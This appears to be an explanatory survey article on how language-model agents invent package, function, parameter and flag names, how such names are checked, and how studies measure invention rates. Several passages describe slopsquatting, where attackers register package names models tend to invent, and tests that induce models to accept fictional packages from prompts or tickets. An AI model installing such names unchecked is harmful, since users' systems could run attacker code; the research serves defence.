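# Invented functions, parameters, flags and packages in the actions of language-model agents

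## What an agent must name correctly, and how a name is checked

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts on a computer. The model writes a command or request, a surrounding program carries it out, and the result comes back to the model as text. Almost all of these actions require names, such as the name of a software package to install, a function to call or an option on a command. Models sometimes name a package that nobody has published or a function that the library does not contain. Researchers mostly call such names "hallucinated". An *invented name* is the name of a function, parameter, flag, tool or package that a model uses as if it existed when it does not.

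Most invented names delay an agent only slightly, because the computer returns an error. Some do harm, for instance when an attacker has registered a package under a name that models tend to invent (slopsquatting). Invented names also raise the more theoretical question of whether a model that writes a nonexistent option has made a one-off mistake or is relying on a stable but false picture of the tool (a *confabulated interface*).

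### One task, step by step

*StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent's loop, in which the model generates a structured action, the environment executes it, and the harness (the program around the model) returns an observation. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) models the same loop as a decision problem under partial observation. The agent never sees the true state of its environment. It acts on a running picture of that environment, which the paper calls a "belief state", and updates it after each observation. The hidden state relevant to names includes which packages a registry currently holds and which version of a library is installed.

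Suppose a user asks an agent to shrink a holiday photo for a web page and write a caption with the current weather in New York. The agent installs and imports Pillow, a Python library for images. It calls a function to resize the photo, lists the folder to confirm the new file is there, and asks a weather tool for the temperature. The request to the weather tool is a *structured tool call*, which consists of a tool name and named arguments. The harness parses the call and runs it. The agent can invent something at any of these steps.

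| Step | A name that works | An invented name | Reference list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install a package | `pip install Pillow` | `pip install quick-photo-shrinker` | The package registry |
| Import it | `import PIL` | `import pillow` | The modules on this machine |
| Call a function | `photo.resize((400, 300))` | `photo.shrink_to((400, 300))` | The installed version of the library |
| Set a parameter | `photo.resize(size=(400, 300))` | `photo.resize((400, 300), keep_aspect=True)` | The same |
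| Run a command with a flag | `ls --sort=time` | `ls --sort-by-date` | The command's help text |
| Call a tool | `get_weather` with `location` | `fetch_weather` with `location` | The tool's schema |

All six inventions are harmless because each produces an error message and leaves the photo unchanged. However, the fictional `quick-photo-shrinker` is harmless only as long as nobody publishes a package under that name.

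A language model writes text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. For each position, it computes how probable every possible next token is, given the text so far, and the software around it picks one. A parameter such as `keep_aspect` may therefore come out in two or three tokens, each a likely continuation of the text before it. If the context includes the tool's definition or a help text, the model can copy the name from there. Otherwise it relies on regularities that training left in its weights. In both cases, the model produces the name without looking it up, and a real name and an invented one have the same form in the output. Only the harness, or the computer when it tries to run the action, can check whether the name exists.

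### The reference lists

Shan and colleagues give this lookup a formal shape. An action *a* takes certain things for granted, for example that a module exists or that it exports a certain symbol; call the set of these assumptions φ(*a*). A probe ψ(*p*, *s*) tests one assumption *p* against *s*, the state of the workspace just before the action runs. The action counts as hallucinated if the set

H(*a*, *s*) = { *p* ∈ φ(*a*) : ψ(*p*, *s*) = false }

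has anything in it. One of their examples turns on a single capital letter: an agent imports `env` from a module that exports only `Env`. On this definition a name is never invented in itself, only relative to a state, and so the verdict can be no better than the list that stands in for the state.

The most exact list is a *schema*, the machine-readable definition of a tool. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out a widely used schema format, part of an open standard for connecting models to outside tools. Each tool has a name and an input schema that gives its parameters and their types. The weather tool in the specification's example has one parameter, `location`, which is a required string. A server must list its current tools on request, so a tool missing from that list does not exist for the agent. The list is complete when the server sends it, but the server may add or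 drop tools later, and it may show different tools to users with different access rights.

Schema validation can miss invented parameters. Under the Model Context Protocol, a schema that only declares its input to be an "object" accepts any extra properties unless the tool's developer explicitly forbids them. The `get_weather` example does not forbid them, so a call that adds an invented `units` argument passes validation. A call that writes `city` in place of `location` fails because the required `location` argument is missing.

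Package names can be checked against a *registry*, a public store from which people install software by name. Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, examined five registries, including PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A registry shows whether a name is currently published. Anyone may claim a free name, so the answer can change, and researchers who check names against a registry have to report the date of the check. A match shows only that a package with this name exists, not that it is the package the model's code assumes. Li and Gao add that a model can attach an invented version number to a real package, and a check of the name alone would miss that.

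A Python package has a *package name*, used to install it, and an *import name*, used in code. The two can differ. Pillow installs as `Pillow` but imports as `PIL`, because it began as a copy of an older library with that name. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package* describes matching names as a convention that no registry enforces, and warns against installing a package `foo` just because some code contains `import foo`. Several packages can also supply the same import name. Import names are case-sensitive, but the installer treats `Awesome_Package` and `awesome-package` as the same package name, so a naive text comparison would report a real package as invented.

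A researcher counting invented packages who takes `cv2` from an import line and searches PyPI for it has the wrong string, since the package is `opencv-python`. Cannon (2025), in *PEP 794*, a proposal to change Python's packaging standards, wrote that there is "no clean, easy, accurate way" to get from one name to the other. He proposed that each package declare its import names. According to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Core metadata specifications*, version 2.5, which his proposal introduces, was approved in September 2025. This only partly solves the problem, because the declarations are optional and Cannon advises tools to treat them as potentially inaccurate.

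Function and parameter names are checked against the version of the library that the agent has installed. Python does this itself, but only when it reaches the line that uses the name. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) matches each kind of invention to the error it raises: a missing library raises a "module not found" error, a missing function an attribute or import error, and a nonexistent parameter a type error. Type errors also have other causes, so the error message alone does not prove an invention.

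Help texts are the weakest of these lists. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) built a checker that collects the flags of 482 command-line tools from their help output and manual pages. It rejected 198 valid commands, in every case because its parser had missed a real flag. For example, grep accepts the British spelling `--colour`, which a parser may miss. Althoubi's two other checks, which use the shell itself to test the command's syntax and whether the program exists, never rejected a valid command.

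Better parsing would not close the whole gap, because some programs deliberately leave real flags out of their help. A flag's absence from the help is therefore a reason to suspect that it was invented, but does not prove it. Python's *argparse*, the standard module for reading command-line options, has a setting that hides a flag from the help. By default it also accepts any unambiguous abbreviation of a long flag. If a script defines `--overwrite-all` and no other flag beginning with `--overwrite`, it will accept `--overwrite` even though the help does not list it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the help for Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent, omits a few flags while their features are in preview, and the number of long options it lists rose from 62 to 67 between two versions. Anthropic's *cli reference* explains that the option `--permission-mode`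 accepts the value `default`, although the help lists only the alias `manual`.

### Four errors that look alike

The word "hallucination" covers more than invented names. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 60 papers, lists distinguishing a hallucination from an ordinary mistake among the field's open problems. Both produce wrong code. According to the review, only a hallucination is confident and unfounded, but the code itself does not show this. Usage therefore varies. Shan and colleagues include wrong file paths and similar errors, which together make up 43% of their cases, while *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* excludes syntax errors, which it likens to bad grammar. Checking a name against a list avoids the argument about confidence, but it finds only some of the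 errors, since people often use "hallucination" for four different kinds.

In the simplest case, the name does not exist, like `shrink_to` in the photo task. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) gives an example from Android code, in which a model replacing an outdated audio call used a constant, `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, that the relevant class does not have. The same paper separates out "misplaced members", which are real methods that the model calls on the wrong kind of object. A search through all the names in the library would find such a method, but a search through the methods of that object would not. The second search matches what the computer will do, but the checker must first work out what kind of object the code is handling.

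A real name can also be the wrong one for the task. If the agent had written `photo.crop((0, 0, 400, 300))`, Pillow would have kept only the top left corner of the photo. Every name in that line exists, so checking the names against a reference list would not catch the mistake. Catching it requires knowing what the user wanted. *LibEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests models on particular versions of libraries, has a separate category for functions that exist in the target version but are not the intended ones. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026), a study of problems in real projects, counts 36 cases of a wrongly chosen function separately from 68 in which the function or attribute did not exist.

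Some names are real but belong to another version of the software. Older Pillow code often passes the constant `Image.ANTIALIAS` to `resize`, but Pillow's developers removed that constant in version 10. A check against the current version rejects it just as it would reject an invented name. Only a list of the earlier version's names can show that it once existed, and a study without such a list will count old names as invented. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) therefore separates outdated calls, code that mixes old and new calls, and functions that never existed. A name can also be too new for the installed version. Claude Code's flag `--restricted` requires version 2.1.248 or later, so an agent that writes it correctly from the newest documentation will fail on an older installation.

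The fourth error is giving a real parameter an invented value. In `ls --sort=date`, the flag is real, but the value for sorting by date is `time`. *When LLMs Lag Behind* reproduces a case where GPT-4o-mini chose the right function and real parameters but set the `rule` parameter to an identifier that the paper counts as outside the accepted set. If a tool's definition lists the permitted values, a checker can test a value the same way it tests a name, but often the definition gives only a type or a range. *Experience Rot* (2026) tests agents on tools whose values change meaning between versions, so that January is month 1 in one version and month 0 in the other. An agent that still uses 1 for January in the second version asks for February, even though the parameter is correct and the value is permitted.

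### Clean and silent failures

How much harm an error does depends largely on whether anyone notices it. Althoubi specifies the correct effect of each action before running it, then sorts the outcomes into three classes. In a success, the action has the specified effect. In a *clean failure*, the computer rejects the action or the action has no effect, and the agent learns of the failure and can try again. In a *silent failure*, the action has the wrong effect and no signal follows.

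`ls --sort-by-date` fails cleanly: the command prints an error saying it does not recognise the option, which the agent can read and use to correct itself. The invented `units` argument can fail silently. Suppose the agent calls `get_weather` with `location` set to New York and `units` set to Celsius. The schema allows the extra argument, the server ignores it, and the call returns 72, in Fahrenheit. If the reply does not include the unit, the caption will give the temperature as 72 degrees Celsius. Adding one line to the schema to forbid extra properties would have made the call fail cleanly. The model's mistake would have been the same, which supports Althoubi's view that the form of an action determines whether anyone can catch the mistake in time.

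Even a clean failure can delay an agent or lead it to fail the task. Shan and colleagues followed 1,606 episodes in which a coding agent's command rested on a false assumption about its environment, including wrong paths. When the agent recovered, it needed a median of three more steps. In 30% of the episodes, it never retried the failed command, continued for a median of 18 steps and failed the task. The error message also has to reach the model. Under the Model Context Protocol, an application should pass a tool's own errors on to the model, but passing on an "unknown tool" error is optional.

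A programmer who copies a suggestion from a chat window has a chance to notice a strange package name, but an agent can act on the name before anyone reads it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the permission requests Claude Code showed them, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with those requests switched off. Since August 2026, new sessions on several Anthropic plans have by default sent each action to an automated classifier instead of asking the user. The classifier checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment, and a misspelled flag or an ignored argument may be none of these.

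## Measuring how often models invent packages

Published figures for how often language models invent packages range from 0.22% to more than 90%. Some models invent far more than others, but much of this range comes from researchers using different prompts, collecting package names from different parts of the answers, and dividing by different totals.

### From a prompt to a percentage

Every study uses the same basic method. Researchers give a model a set of coding prompts, extract the package names from its answers, look up each name in a registry and divide the number of invented names by some total.

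Researchers can get the package names from three places. An install command such as `pip install Pillow` is exactly what a user or agent would run, but models seldom write one unprompted. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) found install commands in only 7% of the output they collected for *We Have a Package for You!*. Import lines are more common, but they contain import names rather than package names. Asking the model which packages its code needs does produce package names, but the model may invent one in its answer that the code never used.

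Mistakes in extracting package names can greatly inflate the measured rate. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, with a tool that flags suspicious package names and lets the model try again. The tool's first version mistook abbreviations such as `np`, and English words from the text around the code, for packages. By its count, the model still named a bad package after its second attempt on 79% of prompts. When the tool read only the code, the figure fell to 57%. Adding a table of 24 known mismatches between import names and package names helped bring it down to 30%. The three sets of prompts overlapped but were not identical, but the model was the same throughout, so most of the fall probably came from the changes to the tool.

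Looking names up on PyPI can wrongly count real modules as invented. Python's standard library modules, such as `os` and `json`, come with the language, so PyPI does not list them. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found that counting these modules as invented raised the measured rate for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points. The error also reversed a ranking. Models that revised their own answers appeared to invent more packages than models that took the most likely token each time (28.4% against 27.4%), but they invented slightly fewer once the standard library was counted correctly (19.0% against 19.3%).

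Studies also differ in the date they use for the lookup. Spracklen and colleagues compared all names with one list from January 2024. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) counted a package as invented if it was first registered after the model's training data ends. This rule fits the study's question, which was whether the model could have learned the name or only guessed it, but it can count a name as invented even when an agent could install the package. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) compared the date each package first appeared with the time the model wrote its name. This is the most useful rule for judging an agent's actions, because it shows whether the package existed when the agent would have tried to install it.

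An invented name passes any of these checks if a package with that name happens to exist. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) describe a model that recommended `pywfm` for reading files from an oscilloscope. The PyPI package with that name is an unrelated machine-learning tool from 2015. Such matches will be more common in larger registries. Krishna and colleagues suggest this is one reason models seemed to invent fewer packages in JavaScript than in Rust, since npm held about 20 times as many names as Rust's registry, crates.io. The same effect could make models look better over time. PyPI grew from about 605,000 packages in January 2025 to 857,000 in July 2026, so some guesses that would once have failed now match an existing package.

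Finally, the researcher has to choose what to divide by. The two most common choices are:

- *mention rate* = invented package references ÷ all package references
- *generation rate* = responses with at least one invented package ÷ all responses

Suppose a model receives four prompts. It declines the first, names one real package in answer to each of the next two, and answers the fourth with ten packages, five of them invented. Five of the 12 packages named are invented, so the mention rate is 42%. One of the four responses contains an invented package, so the generation rate is 25%. A researcher could also average the invented share across the four prompts, counting the declined one as zero, which gives 12.5%.

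The gap can be just as wide in real data. Djire and colleagues asked Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a very small model from Alibaba, to recommend Rust packages. It invented 63.1% of all the names it gave, but the average share per prompt was only 39.8%, because the prompts that drew long lists also had a larger share of invented names. For someone running an agent, the generation rate is usually more useful, since one bad name can make an installation fail.

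### The 2024 baseline

Most later work starts from the study by Spracklen and colleagues, who tested 16 models in Python and 14 of those in JavaScript as well. Half of the prompts were popular questions from the programming help site Stack Overflow. For the other half, the researchers had a language model turn descriptions of popular packages into coding tasks, one per package. This produced 19,200 code samples for each combination of model and language, 576,000 in all.

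The models referred to packages 2.23 million times, and 440,445 of these references (19.7%) were to packages that did not exist. The average rate of invented packages was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open models, which anyone can download and run. There were 205,474 distinct invented names, so each appeared about twice on average.

The 19.7% figure depends heavily on which models the study included, since 13 of the 16 were open. The comparison between commercial and open models is also narrow, because all three commercial models were versions of OpenAI's GPT, while the open ones were mostly small and ran in a compressed form that needs less memory. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of being open from the effect of being small.

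Few of the 2.23 million references came from the code itself. The researchers took names from install commands, but they also asked each model which packages its code needed and which would be useful for the original task. For GPT-4 Turbo in Python, install commands supplied only 1,381 of 76,313 references. The rates therefore mainly measure how often models invent packages when asked to list them. A programmer might well ask for such a list after seeing an error message, but an agent that writes and runs its own code may never be asked for one.

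To find out whether the inventions were random, the researchers took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases, never in 39%, and in some of the runs in the other 18%. An attacker would be interested in the names that came back every time, because other users will probably see them too.

Part of this persistence may come from the models' *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. In the main experiment, the researchers asked for package lists at a temperature of 0.01, at which a model almost always picks the most likely token. If they kept that setting for the repeat test, it alone would have made many names recur. At the higher temperatures common in everyday use, the share of names that recur could be lower.

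Most of the invented names were not misspellings. Only 13.4% of those in Python were within two characters of a real package name, and almost half differed from the nearest one by six characters or more. Of the Python names, 8.7% were real packages on npm, the JavaScript registry, but did not exist on PyPI. Models also tended to invent different names, and 81% of the distinct names were each invented by only one model.

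### Five models in April 2026

Churilov put the same prompts to five newer models between April 22 and 28, 2026. They were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model DeepSeek V3.2. Each model answered each prompt once. Five answers are missing from the stored data, which leaves 199,840. Churilov took package names from install commands and import lines, and did not ask the models for lists.

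The first three versions of Churilov's paper reported mention rates of 4.62–6.10% and 127 names that all five models invented, 53 of which an outsider could register. These figures still circulate widely, but the fourth version, from November 2026, replaces them. For that version, Churilov checked every remaining name against the live registries, using two independent methods for each registry, and repeated the whole check at least 12 hours later. He counted a name as absent only if all four lookups agreed.

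| Model | Mention rate | Generation rate | Responses without usable code | Generation rate among the other responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.1% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.5% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest mention rate in the table but the lowest generation rate, mainly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. A response without code contains no packages, so it doesn't affect the mention rate, but it still counts as a response and lowers the generation rate. The last column divides each generation rate by the share of prompts the model answered with code. On that measure, GPT-5.4-mini is in the middle of the group.

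The responses Churilov calls refusals include empty answers and answers that just say "none", and some Stack Overflow questions do not call for code at all, so a refusal is not necessarily a sign of caution. He ran GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, and did not test whether a higher setting would have changed the result.

The differences between the top three mention rates are too small to be statistically reliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a reliably lower rate than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, although smaller models usually invent more. Earlier versions of the paper attributed this partly to Haiku's use of extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before it answers. Churilov has withdrawn that explanation because his code never turned on extended thinking for either model.

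### Where a fifth of the inventions went

The correction lowered every model's mention rate by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of invented references fell from 1,394 to 1,098, and the mention rate from 4.62% to 3.63%. The 296 references that Churilov removed break down as follows:

| Reason for removing the reference | Number |
|---|---|
| It was the import name of a real package | 189 |
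| The package already existed when the model wrote its name | 51 |
| No registry would accept the name | 44 |
| The lookups did not settle whether the name was invented | 11 |
| It was a spelling variant of an existing package | 1 |

Almost two thirds of the removed references were import names in correct code, which the earlier method had looked up as package names. Churilov now uses a public table that matches import names to packages. But he still treats a name as suspect if a model used it even once in an install command, because an installer fetches whatever package has exactly that name.

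The 51 existing packages were missing from the older method's reference lists, which dated from 2025, before the models wrote their answers. Whether to count the 44 unacceptable names, some of which contained spaces or line breaks, is more a matter of judgement. Churilov is concerned with attackers, who could never register such names. But an agent that tried to install one would still fail, so a study of wasted steps might count them.

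The remaining errors could make the measured rates too high or too low. The table covers about 1,157 import names, so rarer mismatches still count as inventions. But Churilov's tool does not read requirements files or the commands of other installers such as Yarn and Poetry, so it will miss any invented names there. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make the rates look too low.

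### Has the problem become smaller?

Churilov concludes that the five models are about as good as the best commercial models of 2024. He compares his lowest mention rate, 3.63% across both languages, with the older study's Python-only rate of 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo's rate for both languages together was 3.76%, which is also close to his.

The comparison changes when the languages are separated. In Python, the three OpenAI models of the 2024 study had mention rates of 3.6–5.8%, and the five models of 2026 have rates of 4.4–6.0%. In JavaScript, the range fell from 4.0–8.7% to 1.7–2.9%. Every model now has a higher rate in Python, whereas the average rate in 2024 was higher in JavaScript. Taken at face value, the newer models have improved a great deal in JavaScript and not at all in Python.

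The change of method may explain part of this. Krishna and colleagues also took names from import lines, and they tested models from roughly the same period as the older study. In January 2025 they reported more inventions in Python than in JavaScript, with an average of 23% of Python responses containing an invented package, against 15% of JavaScript responses. Import names differ from package names especially often in Python, so taking names from import lines creates more chances to miscount there. Churilov argues that the gap is real because it remained after he corrected for these differences, but his table of import names is incomplete. Settling the question would require applying both methods to the same answers.

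There is better evidence that open models have caught up. DeepSeek V3.2 is open, and its mention rate of 4.80% is in the middle of the commercial group. It is also very large, with 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which fits the suspicion that the gap in 2024 had more to do with size than with openness. Small open models still do much worse. Djire and colleagues asked eight of them, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, for lists of packages in four languages, and between 16% and 48% of the names did not exist. In the three model families with two sizes to compare, the larger version's rate was 18 to 20 percentage points lower.

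### Names that all five models invent

Churilov found 2,282 distinct invented names, 104 of which occurred in the answers of all five models. These shared names are only about 5% of the list, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented references, or 42%. The 2024 finding that 81% of names came from a single model does not reflect this, because it is based on counting each name once, however often it appears. Most invented names are rare, and the common ones are much more likely to be shared.

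The shared names also look more like real ones. Just over half of them (54) are one character away from an existing package, while only 13.4% of the invented Python names in the older study were within two characters of one. The comparison is rough because the registries have grown since then, and a name is more likely to be close to a real one in a larger registry.

Four of the 104 names are modules of Ember, a JavaScript framework that ships them inside its main package. Importing one in an Ember project is correct, and only installing it separately fails. Attackers can't exploit these names, because Ember's developers own the prefix they begin with. This leaves 12 npm names that an outsider could register, according to a review by the security company Socket. There is no current count for Python, because PyPI's security team reported that 41 names on the earlier list were free to register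 but did not specify which, and the list has since changed. Churilov has therefore dropped the old total of 53 without replacing it.

### Ordinary requests and requests for a fictional package

In the main experiments of both studies, the user described a task and the model chose the packages, but the kind of prompt still made a clear difference. In the 2024 study, all 16 models invented more Python packages when the question concerned a recent topic. In Churilov's, prompts written by a language model produced mention rates of about 5%, roughly twice the rates for questions from Stack Overflow.

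Nearly all the models in the 2024 study showed the opposite pattern, inventing more packages on the Stack Overflow questions. This is possibly because Spracklen and colleagues asked for useful packages after every question, even those that needed none, which may have led models to make some up. Churilov counted only the packages that a model introduced on its own. If this explanation is right, an agent told to list dependencies for every task would invent more packages than one that may leave the list empty.

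The rates rise further when the user asks for a package that does not exist. Krishna and colleagues call the results *induced* hallucinations and found them almost twice as common as *natural* ones. But they had few prompts of this kind, and the whole experiment was small. Each model gave 455 answers per language, so the lowest rate they report, 0.22%, is a single response.

Dasu and colleagues wrote 270 requests that nobody can fulfil for a larger test of 17 open models. Some requests asked for mathematically impossible programs, and others for packages or features that do not exist. Another language model judged the answers and agreed with human labels in 94% of the cases the researchers checked. When a request named a fictional npm package, the models treated the package as real 94% of the time, compared with 87% for Rust packages and 63% for Python. One request asked for help with a nonexistent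 npm package for loading settings from a file. DeepSeek V3.2 responded with an install command, a list of options and a security tip, and 15 of the other 16 models also treated the package as real.

DeepSeek V3.2 is the only model tested by both Churilov and Dasu and colleagues, so its results show how much the prompt matters. In Churilov's study, 2.9% of its package references on ordinary JavaScript tasks were invented. When Dasu and colleagues asked it for fictional npm and Rust packages, it complied with all 22 requests. The first figure is a share of package references and the second is a share of requests. DeepSeek may also have changed the model behind its service around the time of Churilov's test, but neither difference comes close to explaining such a large gap.

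Misspelled names caused far less trouble. When a request misspelled a real package's name, the models used the wrong name only 14% of the time and otherwise mostly corrected it. They seem to detect misspellings much more readily than normal-looking names of packages that don't exist. However, Dasu and colleagues cite earlier work by Twist and colleagues, who found that misspellings can lead models to import nonexistent packages.

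Dasu and colleagues also gave the models 91 similar requests that did have a solution, and only one of the 1,547 responses was a mistaken refusal. Size didn't help much with fictional packages. The five largest models still accepted the fictional npm and Rust packages 85% of the time, compared with 100% for the smallest. The best of the five, MiniMax-M3, accepted half, but on 28 of 361 prompts it reasoned for so long that it reached its output limit before answering.

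The wording around the request also mattered. The models went along with 64% of all the impossible requests that sounded like routine work, such as an example for a company's internal documentation, and 43% of those from somebody who said they were learning the language. Each request appeared in only one wording, so some of this difference may come from the requests themselves. Dasu and colleagues suggest that a system that turns issue-tracker tickets into prompts could be at greater risk than a chat window, because tickets read like work that someone has already approved.

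Small models react the same way. Djire and colleagues collected package names that other models had invented and told eight small models to install and use them. For Google's Gemma 3 4B in JavaScript, the mention rate rose from 14.6% on ordinary prompts to 88.6%. Mistral 7B, which had the lowest overall rate on ordinary prompts, reached between 47% and 77%, depending on the language. The rate fell in only one of the 32 combinations of model and language, Qwen 2.5 1.5B in Rust, which already invented most of its packages on ordinary prompts.

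Raj and Sahu found a similar pattern with Llama 3.1 8B. After one retry, their tool still flagged a package as invented on 0–10% of routine tasks and on 40–73% of prompts designed to make the model invent packages. The absolute rates deserve little weight because half of the flagged names exist on PyPI. One was `skimage`, the correct import name for the image library scikit-image.

It is debatable whether a model that repeats a user's fictional name has invented anything, but it treats the name as real and usually adds functions and options that it certainly did invent. These tests measure whether a model objects to a bad name, while the ordinary prompts measure how often it produces one. An agent needs to do well on both because it gets names from tickets, web pages and other people's code as well as from its own weights.

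### When the model can look names up

The rates above all describe models answering from memory. Many agents can also search the web, query a registry, or try to install a package and read the error. Churilov left such agents out of his study, and remarks that looking things up could eliminate the inventions altogether.

The nearest test had more discouraging results. Djire and colleagues searched a registry for entries related to each task and put the five best matches into the prompt. This lowered the average share of invented packages across all models and languages from 29.7% to 18.1%. In JavaScript, however, the share rose for seven of the eight models, and the average rose by 12.7 percentage points. The researchers suspect that the npm index or the way they searched it caused the increase. These were small models that could not choose their own searches, so a capable agent might do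 considerably better. But it would still have to decide to search, and the models that described fictional packages in such detail rarely showed any doubt that would have prompted them to check.

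## Measuring invented functions and parameters in code

After installing a real package, an agent still has to call functions that exist in it and pass parameters they accept. How often a model gets this wrong depends heavily on how well it could have learned the library. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed code that uses SciPy, a long-established scientific library, it named a nonexistent function in 0.5% of its answers. Four small models from an earlier generation got 85% of the calls to a company's private functions wrong. The figures come from different tests, and the second also includes misuse of real functions.

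### From a call to a verdict

Researchers can check a call such as `photo.resize((400, 300), keep_aspect=True)` in three steps. First, they resolve the function by working out that `photo` is a Pillow image and finding `resize` among the functions for Pillow images in the installed version. Second, they compare the arguments with the function's *signature*, the list of parameters it accepts. In Pillow, `resize` accepts `size`, `resample`, `box` and `reducing_gap`, and requires only `size`. The call supplies `size` with the two numbers, but it fails because `resize` has no `keep_aspect` parameter. Third, they run the code, which also tests the values. `photo.resize("small")` passes the first two steps because it supplies something for `size`, and fails only when Python runs it.

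Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, checked calls against function signatures without running the real functions. For each function they wrote a stub, a dummy with the same parameters, and counted a call as valid if Python could match its arguments to the stub. This suits cloud services, where a real call needs an account and may delete files. But a call that leaves out a required argument also fails the test, even if every name in it is real.

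Tools such as Mypy and Pyright do *static checking*, which means they read the code without running it. They can find the function that a call refers to only if the code shows what kind of object each variable holds, and Python code often doesn't.

```python
from PIL import Image

def make_small(photo, **options):
    return photo.resize((400, 300), **options)

make_small(Image.open("beach.jpg"), keep_aspect=True)
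```

The parameter `keep_aspect` is still invented, but a static checker will usually accept this program. The `**options` in the definition lets `make_small` take any keyword and pass it on, so the checker finds no error in the last line. Inside the function, the checker cannot determine that `photo` is an image, so it cannot look up the signature of `resize`. It would miss an invented function such as `photo.shrink_to` there for the same reason. The error appears only when the program runs and Pillow rejects the keyword.

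Functions that accept any keyword also lead to the opposite error. In the plotting library Matplotlib, the function `plot` accepts `linewidth` although its signature does not list it, because `plot` passes extra keywords to another part of the library. A checker that relied on the signature would wrongly report `linewidth` as invented. *LibEvoBench* acknowledges that some of the parameters it counts as nonexistent may be valid for this reason. If a function ignores extra keywords, as the weather server did with `units`, running the code will not expose an invented one either.

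Counting run-time errors also tends to overstate the number of inventions. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* reviewed 600 failures of the types that inventions cause, 200 from each of three sets of coding tasks. In two of the sets, over a third of the failures occurred because the task was unclear about its input or output. For instance, a task might mention a "dataset" and then test the code with an array when the model had written code for a table. In the third set, which had the longest task descriptions, the share was 1.1%. The reviewers also judged that static checking could catch at most 77% of the failures in one set and 48.5% in another.

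### Invented names and misused ones

In *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models*, Zhuo, He and colleagues (2025) sorted wrong calls by hand. They took 3,000 functions used in Python code on GitHub and 3,000 used in Java, and hid either the function's name or its arguments. Three code-completion models filled the gaps: StarCoder-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and the 2024 version of GitHub Copilot. The researchers then examined answers that differed from the original code. The percentages below are for Copilot in Python, but some examples come from Java or other models.

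| Kind of answer | Example | Function names | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | `setCubic`, which the library does not contain | 33.0% | 25.0% |
| Real but wrong for the task | `np.abs`, where the code needed the length of a vector | 25.0% | 6.0% |
| Something missing | A call without its required `appContext` | 7.7% | 29.0% |
| Something redundant | `initialize()` after a function that already initializes | 7.0% | 12.0% |
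| Acceptable after all | A different call that also works | 27.3% | 28.0% |

Invention was the most common fault in function names. In arguments, Copilot left out something required slightly more often than it made something up.

The percentages are shares of only the answers that differed from the original, so they are much higher than the rates across all calls. Copilot reproduced the programmer's function name in 63.7% of the Python cases. If the reviewed answers are typical of the rest, Copilot invented about 12% of all the function names it supplied, and Qwen2.5-Coder about 4%.

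Even these estimates are probably somewhat high. Zhuo and colleagues worked from isolated snippets with no information about library versions, so they had no category for outdated functions and may have counted some as invented. Their "invented" arguments also include invented values. In one case, a model used a real function and a real parameter to ask an Android app for a list called `navigation_main_menu_titles`, when the app's list was called `navigation_main_titles`. Because the study's three models are now old, it is most useful for showing how much apparent invention is something else.

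### Common, rare and private functions

A model can reproduce a function name from memory only if it could have learned the name in training. Jain and colleagues tested this with CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 Python tasks that use Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Each task has a few lines of code and a comment describing the next step, and stops just before the call. To estimate how often a model might have seen each function, they counted how often its name appears in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code used to train models. The table gives the share of calls that matched the stub.

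| Model | Common functions (over 100 uses) | Less common (11–100) | Rare (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.7% | 78.7% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.2% | 70.0% | 34.8% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 88.8% | 57.3% | 24.7% |
| CodeGemma-2B | 79.5% | 26.7% | 4.5% |

The 2-billion-parameter CodeGemma comes within 15 points of GPT-4o on common functions, but GPT-4o gets over eight times as many calls right on rare ones. Strong models seem to need fewer examples to learn a function, though all 12 models in the study failed on most of the rare functions.

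GPT-4o's 61% failure rate on rare functions includes calls to real functions with the wrong arguments and calls to real functions other than the one the task required, as well as invented functions. Some of the rare functions were also new, so they may not have been in a model's training data. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how closely The Stack v2 resembles GPT-4o's training data. Still, the decline is steep and appears in every model, so it is hard to attribute to any of these complications alone.

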